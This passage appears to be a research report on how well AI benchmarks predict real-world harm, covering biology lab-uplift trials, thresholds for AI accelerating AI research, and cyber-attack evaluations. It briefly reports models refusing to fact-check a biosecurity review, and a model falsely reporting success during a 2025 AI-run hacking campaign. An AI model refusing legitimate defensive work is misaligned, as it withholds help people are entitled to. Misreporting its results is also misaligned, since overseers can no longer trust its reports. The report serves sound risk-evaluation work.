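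On most of the tests, models working alone did better than novices who used them. On one test of molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49 percent and novices with models scored 25 percent. Some novices apparently overruled correct answers or failed to ask for them. Deferring to a model is a good strategy when the model is usually right, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more tended to score higher.

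The only set of tasks on which models did not help was a long virology design problem. Novices scored 58 percent without models and 53 percent with them. Everyone already had the published paper describing the method, so a model could not help by finding it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret. But it suggests that some uplift comes from finding the right source, and disappears when the control group already has it.

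The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar gain in written work. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gives no success rates or comparison group, so these results can't be compared with Active Site's trial.

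In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

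One more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt, bringing the totals to four with o1 and two without. The paper gives a total of three without o1, which doesn't match the results it describes. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so they contributed to some of the successes in both groups.

| Study | Participants | What they did | Internet only | With models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
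| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and computing tasks | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct |
| AISI | Non-experts | Wrote a laboratory protocol | Comparison group | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Grew cells in a laboratory | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded |
| Hong and colleagues | The same 153 | Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |
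| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three-day laboratory procedure, first attempt | 1 of 5 succeeded | 3 of 5 succeeded |

The studies suggest that models help a lot with written work, but that their benefit in the laboratory is small or uncertain. The two laboratory results are compatible, because a modest benefit would fit both and a study of ten people is too small to contradict a trial of 153.

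The two laboratory studies also show how hard it is to choose a suitable task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can do, so that any uplift can be detected, and they thought their own procedure was too easy. Active Site's core sequence met that standard, but it was so hard that almost nobody in either group finished. A useful task must be too hard for most people without a model but feasible for many people with one, and researchers can't know whether a task meets both conditions until they have run the trial.

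### What forecasters expected

The Active Site result surprised most of the people who had tried to forecast it. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. At 27 percent, about 21 people in the model group would have finished, but four did.

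| | Forecast, internet only | Forecast, with models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were the furthest off. They greatly overestimated what novices could do even without AI, though they might have been expected to stress how hard laboratory work is to learn. The groups were small, so their ranking is tentative. Still, the result is a warning for anyone building a causal threat model, because the stage probabilities in those models often come from such specialists. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how fast benchmark scores would rise, but they overestimated how much higher scores would help a novice.

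The survey also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent before the results and 0.2 percent afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 percent of the model group succeeded and still 5 percent of the internet group. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so they thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk.

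The risk rises by less than the uplift because the forecast covers laboratory accidents and skilled attackers as well as novices. If the risk from novices rose fivefold and nothing else changed, a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent would mean that novices made up about a third of the original risk. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and some may have doubted that success in the trial would carry over to a real attack. But their answers connect a possible test result to a change in the probability of harm, which a benchmark score can't do by itself.

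After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of the model group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. A later review of the transcripts gives some reason to think these predictions are too low.

### Where the novices went wrong

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the DNA assembly task. They went through the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where people had failed. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. Both choices required analysing sequences on a computer.

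In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials were recorded as requesting the right ones, but only 12 of them went on to produce the correct DNA. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

The notebooks, however, show that many people requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded in the laboratory.

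| Stage reached | People in the model group | Lost before the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started the trial | 77 | 17 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 27 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 4 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 17 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 | |

Thirty-one people failed because of a wrong choice that a model could in principle have corrected, and 17 failed after making the right choices. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41 percent), not the 12 out of 56 (21 percent) that the original figures implied.

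The wrong choices often came from the models. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and materials. They also noticed that people with models requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better.

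If a newer model had led all 60 people to the right pieces and method, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have produced the correct DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high. The 29 who made the right choices may well have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case the others would have succeeded less often in the laboratory. The same problem arises in the invented example of skilled and unskilled attackers, where people who do well at one stage tend to do well at the next. Assembling DNA was also only one of three core tasks, so doubling the number who succeeded at it would not necessarily double the number who finished all three.

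The reanalysis covers only people with models, so these figures don't show how the internet group made the same choices. It also included no new laboratory work. The reanalysis gives good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but the size of that uplift is still a guess until someone measures it.

### Tacit skill, model errors and poor prompts

A common explanation for the weak result in the laboratory is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, and some evidence supports it. Of the 29 people who had made the right choices, 17 still failed. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if novices needed to see how to do something rather than read about it. Researchers preparing the Los Alamos pilot found that volunteers using a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio repeatedly got instructions to press a red button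 that their equipment didn't have.

But the results for growing cells don't fit this explanation well. More than half of the internet group managed that task, though researchers had expected it to be especially hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It was also the task on which models seemed to help the most. The models did worst at choosing pieces of DNA, which needs no manual skill. So tacit knowledge is a real obstacle, but it explains less of this result than it first seemed to.

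Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph would often have been the easiest way to show a model what had gone wrong. The model group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group grew more convinced that a model would have helped. In the computer-based study, too, models did better alone than with novices.

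If poor use were the main problem, people who used the models more would probably have done better. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check, but AISI found that novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding is strong evidence about cause, since persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work, and people who are stuck may ask the most questions.

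The effects of model errors and poor prompts are also hard to separate. When a novice asks a vague question and a 2025 model answers it wrongly, both the question and the model contribute to the error, but if a 2026 model answers the same question correctly, the novice's lack of skill no longer matters. Relying on users' inexperience as a safeguard is therefore risky, because developers routinely improve their models for inexperienced users.

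If tacit skill was the main barrier, a company could expect the gap between scores and laboratory results to last, and could discount high scores as a trigger for years. If model errors were the main barrier, the gap could close within the next model or two. The reanalysis makes this second explanation much more likely than it seemed when the trial came out, so a company that cites the 2025 trial as reassurance about a model released in late 2026 is probably relying on outdated evidence.

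### Could a different test have predicted the result?

The Virology Capabilities Test gave little indication that models would fail to help novices choose the right DNA. A computer-based test by AISI gave a better indication. AISI had been testing whether models could design similar pieces of DNA, and found that they could retrieve the right sequences from databases but struggled with the whole design, for example by joining sequences in the wrong order. A similar kind of mistake stopped many of Active Site's participants.

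The trial shows that a high score on one part of laboratory work is weak evidence of ability on another part where people can also get stuck, but it doesn't show that benchmarks are useless for predicting laboratory work. This supports using a causal model to decide which abilities to test, since someone who had listed the stages of the DNA task would have seen that a wrong choice at the start makes every later step pointless. The Active Site trial is also a reason to check in a laboratory whether hard benchmark tasks are as relevant to real-world risk as Ellison and colleagues think.

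Developers are also writing tests that look more like ordinary laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI released 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that real experiments fail and produce ambiguous images and conflicting observations, while many older benchmarks use figures that scientists had selected for publication. The new tasks should better measure whether a model can help with a failed experiment, but they don't measure how well a novice can choose what to show the model or use its answer.

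*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far current biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, also ran into precautionary safeguards. Nearly every model Turner asked to check the review's facts refused because of the subject. In the 2025 computer-based study, by contrast, about 90 percent of the novices with models gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards. The comparison is anecdotal, but it shows that a trigger based on biology scores can hinder people who work on defence as well as those it is meant to stop.

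### Do experts matter more?

Some biosecurity researchers object that the focus on novices is misplaced. A novice needs help with nearly every stage, so a model has to be very good before it makes much difference. An experienced biologist may need help with only one or two stages, can recognise a wrong answer and knows which questions to ask. Models could therefore make a trained person dangerous well before they make a novice dangerous, and a trial with novices would detect that danger too late.

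The available trials with experts mostly fit this argument, although they measured written work. In 2024 OpenAI gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The same year, RAND researchers found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without the models then available. Those models often refused to help, which may have hidden some of their ability.

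Two trials of later models found clearer effects than the two trials from 2024. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, experts with the model scored nearly twice as high on a virus reconstruction task as experts with the internet alone. Anthropic's 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview also found a significant gain, with biologists scoring 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, though even the best of their plans was not fully workable. The tasks differed across trials, so the results don't form a trend line.

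A good reply to the objection is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten experts and 1,000 novices each attempt one attack. If a model raises the experts' chance of success from 10 to 20 percent, it adds one expected success. If it raises the novices' chance from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, it adds four, although each novice is still very likely to fail. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would try, and no laboratory trial can measure that.

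Companies partly avoid the dispute by setting separate thresholds in their frameworks. A trial with novices is relevant to CB-1, which concerns people with a basic technical background. It provides almost no evidence about CB-2, which concerns a model that would replace a rare expert on a well-funded team. To assess CB-2, a company would need to test people with laboratory skills on problems that they can't solve without help.

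Trained scientists seem to face a similar gap between written and practical work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. They mostly use it for legitimate research, so this is only indirect evidence about misuse. The expert trials described here ended with a written plan, and a nearly twofold gain on paper could be much smaller in the laboratory, as it was for novices. It could also be larger, because an expert is more likely to notice when the model has chosen the wrong piece of DNA.

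## Do coding and research scores show how far AI speeds up AI development?

Coding benchmarks leave out much less of the job than biology benchmarks, which leave out the laboratory. AI researchers do most of their work on computers, and the tests use the same kinds of files and tools, so scores should track real ability here if they do anywhere. But in early 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI models that did well on coding tests. A year later, Anthropic's own tests had become too easy to show how close its models were to automating its research.

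### Why research speed has a threshold

Anthropic describes three ways in which automated research could lead to catastrophe. A government that got far ahead in AI could use its lead to develop new means of war and surveillance. Models with dangerous goals could do so much of the research that people lost control of it. Or AI could speed up AI research itself, so that all the other dangers arrived within a short time. The third possibility also undermines the frameworks, because a company that tests its models every few months assumes that they will not change too much between tests.

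Anthropic's best guess is that, of the threats it considers, automated research is the most likely to transform the world, although its staff do not agree on a probability. Outside experts disagree about whether there is much to worry about. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the heavy use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A good measurement of how much AI speeds up research would do much to settle the disagreement.

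### The developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which METR tried to measure the effect on programmers directly. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. The tasks were ordinary bug fixes and new features that took about two hours each. METR decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 62 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test made from real software faults.

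Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and even after finishing the tasks, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

Part of the explanation is that benchmarks like SWE-bench count a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. METR later had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt, on its own, 18 tasks from large projects of this kind. Its code passed the projects' tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the code METR checked by hand was good enough to use without changes. The code had problems such as missing documentation and poor formatting, which the tests did not check. The developers in the trial also knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from AI help and could spot more of its flaws.

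METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, that did not find the slowdown seen in the first. Developers who had taken part in both trials were about 18 percent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent faster, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought these figures were probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, which are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most.

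METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data could not show by how much, and it began redesigning the experiment. A controlled trial becomes harder to run as the tool it tests becomes more useful, which makes it awkward to use as a trigger.

### From task scores to a survey of 16 people

Anthropic has had a threshold for AI research since October 2024 and has rewritten it several times.

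| Date | What would meet the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Fully automating the work of large, top-tier research teams, or accelerating it enough to fit two years of progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that capabilities must improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
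| July 2026 | The same, with a clarification that progress must actually speed up, and that being faster than it would have been without AI is not enough |

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was near the threshold. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests, and it scored 0.613 on another. Anthropic had planned to treat a score below 0.6 on the second set as grounds for ruling out that a model could match an entry-level researcher. That cutoff was based on the test designer's judgement. The score of 0.613 meant only that Anthropic could not use this set to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached that level.

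So Anthropic relied mainly on surveying 16 technical staff about whether better tools and three months of work could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. According to the report, none thought the model met this standard. Staff said it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself, lacked taste, and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic rated the risk as very low.

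METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey could not support that conclusion. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought there was a 45 percent chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought there was none. Staff also read in the title and introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule the threshold in or out, and a heading in the crucial table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

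Five of the 16 had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. One never directly answered the question again, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as negative. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them. It also cited its own trial as a reason to doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

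METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own test results and on the lack of any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research after months of use. This evidence was better than the survey, but much of it did not exist when Anthropic had to decide. A company can't use what happens after release as its trigger for safeguards before release.

Staff also estimated in the survey that the model had raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or a doubling. Anthropic's best estimate from benchmark trends was that progress had been fairly steady for a year, though it had low confidence in this estimate. The median survey answer would have met the threshold if "doubling" had meant doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in April that it did not mean this.

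### What it means to double the rate of progress

Under its current policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate and that the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

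Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

A footnote explains the arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power to train their models, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as effective. Together, these equal a ninefold increase in computing power, which Anthropic calls the effective scaleup. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Each year's gains multiply those of the year before, so the scaleup becomes 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18.

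To compare any other year with the baseline, divide the logarithm of its scaleup by the logarithm of 9:

pace = log(effective scaleup) / log(9)

The table applies this to some invented cases.

| What happens in a year | Gain from computing power | Gain from algorithms | Effective scaleup | Pace | Is the acceleration test met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 | No |
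| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 | No |
| AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 | Yes |
| The company buys far more computing power | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 | No, because AI is not the cause |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, but computing power stops growing | 1× | 9× | 9× | 1 | No, because progress has not sped up |

The test needs a causal claim as well as a trend. The benchmark scores could be the same in the third and fourth rows, but only the third has a feedback loop in which better models produce better models. The last row reflects Anthropic's July change. If other factors keep cancelling out the help from AI, progress may continue at the old pace, but Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of a runaway acceleration. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

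A doubling gives less early warning than it seems to. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, an earlier proposal from the research organisation Forethought, would treat AI as very dangerous once it could triple a company's pace of software progress, and would treat a doubling plausibly due to AI as the warning sign. Forethought counts only software, while Anthropic also counts computing power. In the footnote's example, if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, the pace of overall progress doubles only when the pace of algorithmic progress has tripled, which is already the point at which Forethought would treat AI as very dangerous. The result depends on how much each source contributes to progress, but the gap between the two kinds of doubling could be large.

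Anthropic estimates the pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It plots the models' index scores over time, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a ratio between 1.86 and 4.28 for that model, depending on where the second line starts. So by spring 2026, some starting points already gave much more than a doubling. The threshold was not met because the test also has a causal part, and Anthropic did not think that AI had caused the jump to Mythos Preview.

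### Just under two

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, covered its models as of 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research to low, from very low in February. It said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes.

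To judge whether models could replace its researchers, Anthropic used a newer test called CoBench. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the test uses problems Anthropic's staff had already solved and measures how often a model can find the root cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. CoBench is much closer to the job than a public coding test, but the 85 percent mark is another judgement, like the 0.6 mark that Opus 4.6 passed in February. It is also easier to score a model on diagnosing a solved problem than on choosing which problem to work on.

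Anthropic treats a doubling as a possible early warning. It is most worried about an effective scaleup of 1,000 to 10 billion times within a year, which would be roughly 3 to 10 times the normal pace, using the footnote's baseline.

The public version of the report sounded more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that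 the risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR had also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on internal benchmark results, data on computing power and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark index gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

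*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The factor fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent improvement look faster than it was, or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

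METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. That share is probably enough to satisfy the causal part of the test, which only requires that AI's role be plausible. The benchmark part is harder to settle because the threshold, twice the old pace, is well inside the range of estimates.

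*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the same report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had met it, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. According to Zinner, the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 states that the model itself does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the acceleration test applies to a company's rate of progress, to which many models and people contribute.

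Anthropic used a benchmark trend to place itself close to the threshold and a forecast to place itself over it. The policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects, so the trigger did not fail. But outsiders can't check the forecast, and they can check only part of the trend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster.

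### Similar scores, unequal work

A general index can miss a large difference in research ability. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 points on CoBench but by only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress, on Anthropic's version of the index. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 a full set of general skills because it was meant for internal work.

The index might still be a good measure of the pace of progress over several years, because errors about individual models partly average out, but it is less reliable for judging which of two strong models can do more research.

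Model 2 fell well short of the 85 percent that Anthropic associates with replacing its research staff, but a model can change the pace of research without replacing anyone. A model that does 80 percent of a task well may save a researcher a lot of time, even if the researcher has to finish the job. It may also waste time, as in METR's first trial, if finding the faults takes longer than doing the work. A score for the model working alone doesn't show whether it would save or waste a researcher's time.

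Companies can instead measure what their staff produce, but the result depends a lot on what they count. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 55 percent of the time, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could at most double their output, unless AI also helped with the other work.

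Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses this kind of model to infer the speed of research from a rise in the amount of code. If the amount of code rises by much more than such a limit allows, researchers must be using more code for each result, perhaps because they now test ideas that they would once have dropped. Some of those ideas will be good, but research will not increase in proportion to the code. The share of code that AI writes is even less informative, because even a share of 100 percent doesn't show whether anybody is working faster.

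The overall pace of progress matches the threshold much more closely but takes a long time to measure. METR's estimate compares the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it. If the estimate is right, Anthropic had made about two years of ordinary progress by the time anyone outside could confirm that it was moving twice as fast. A trigger that depended on this confirmation would go off late, and the delay would matter more as progress sped up.

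Self-reports are available much sooner, and staff can describe work that no benchmark covers. Their descriptions of what Opus 4.6 could not do were probably the most useful part of Anthropic's survey, and their productivity estimates the least useful. A company could improve such estimates by asking staff to predict how long particular tasks will take with and without AI, then timing a random sample of those tasks. METR's experience suggests that the company should start while staff are still willing to work without AI.

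Better task scores would also help, but they are getting harder to produce. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of their capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Once models do well on the hardest research tests available, a company has to look at how much faster the people using them are getting, as Anthropic ended up doing in 2026.

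## Which gave the earlier warning of cyber risk, scores or threat models?

Cyber security offers a better check on both kinds of trigger than biology does, because attackers already use AI models, and people can count detected attacks and discovered software flaws. Test scores gave the earliest warnings with even an approximate date. Threat models described the right kind of attack, but not when to expect it. The first well-documented attacks run largely by AI came before any major developer declared that a model had reached its cyber threshold.

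### The attacks of 2025

In the first half of 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its alert threshold for cyber security, but not the critical level. That August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment.

In November Anthropic described a larger campaign it had detected in September. A group that Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of decisions. The model's output also included some false reports of success, so the attackers had to check its results.

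Google DeepMind's alert came a few months before this campaign, though it concerned a different company's model. Other scores looked less alarming. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, scored 27 percent on the company's capture-the-flag hacking challenges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, could complete only 16-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability. That figure is an underestimate, because AISI limited how much text the models could process per task. Attackers also don't need a model that works reliably by itself, since they can choose the targets, split the work into short tasks and try again when one fails.

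Threat models had anticipated this kind of attack. OpenAI's framework had included cyber thresholds since its first version in December 2023, and Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind had studied thousands of real attempts to use AI in attacks, but neither gave a date. SaferAI's scenarios included numbers, but they came out in December, after the campaign. More recently, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) contains nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major attack may happen. If more threat modellers made such predictions, it would be easier to tell whether their models give any warning.

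Companies set their thresholds for much greater harm than the September campaign seems to have caused, so it would be too harsh to call it a missed alarm. But it does show that people can seriously misuse a model before any declared threshold is crossed. Anthropic could see the campaign only because the attackers used its service. When attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company can see what they do, so any count of AI-run attacks is probably too low.

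### OpenAI's first High rating

OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In the newer model's system card, OpenAI rated it below the High threshold for cyber security but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It then began planning as if each new model could reach High, according to TechInformed. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber security.

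OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company used a causal analysis to choose which scores would count. A model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm by these routes and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced ways in, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It assigned each skill a benchmark with an alert threshold. Passing all three thresholds is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be rated High.

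GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it could no longer rule that out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more certain when he called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

The scores alone do not separate this model from its predecessor very clearly.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex, not High | GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High |
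| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
| OpenAI: real flaws in web applications (consistency) | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI: simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and using flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

The capture-the-flag score had given the early warning, but it no longer distinguished between the two models. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, but the two models' scores on the consistency test differ by only three points, or about three attempts out of 102. The clearest gain was on simulated networks, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries.

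Irregular, an outside security company, also tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High. That model equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's categories, though Irregular ran the two in different set-ups. GPT-5.3-Codex failed every challenge in Irregular's test of longer, more realistic operations. The rising scores gave OpenAI about three months' notice, but a different reasonable choice of tests could have changed the date of the declaration.

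### Mythos Preview outruns the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

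Forecasts based on scores had the direction right but underestimated the pace. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over six months, tasks would become 1.7 times as long on the first estimate and 2.4 times as long on the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

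AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulated attack in six of ten attempts and was the first to solve a second network. A company's correct rating of a model in April could therefore be out of date by May, even if no one released a new model.

By then AISI was also running out of difficult tasks. Only six tasks in the set it used for the trend would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the limit on text, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a task length.

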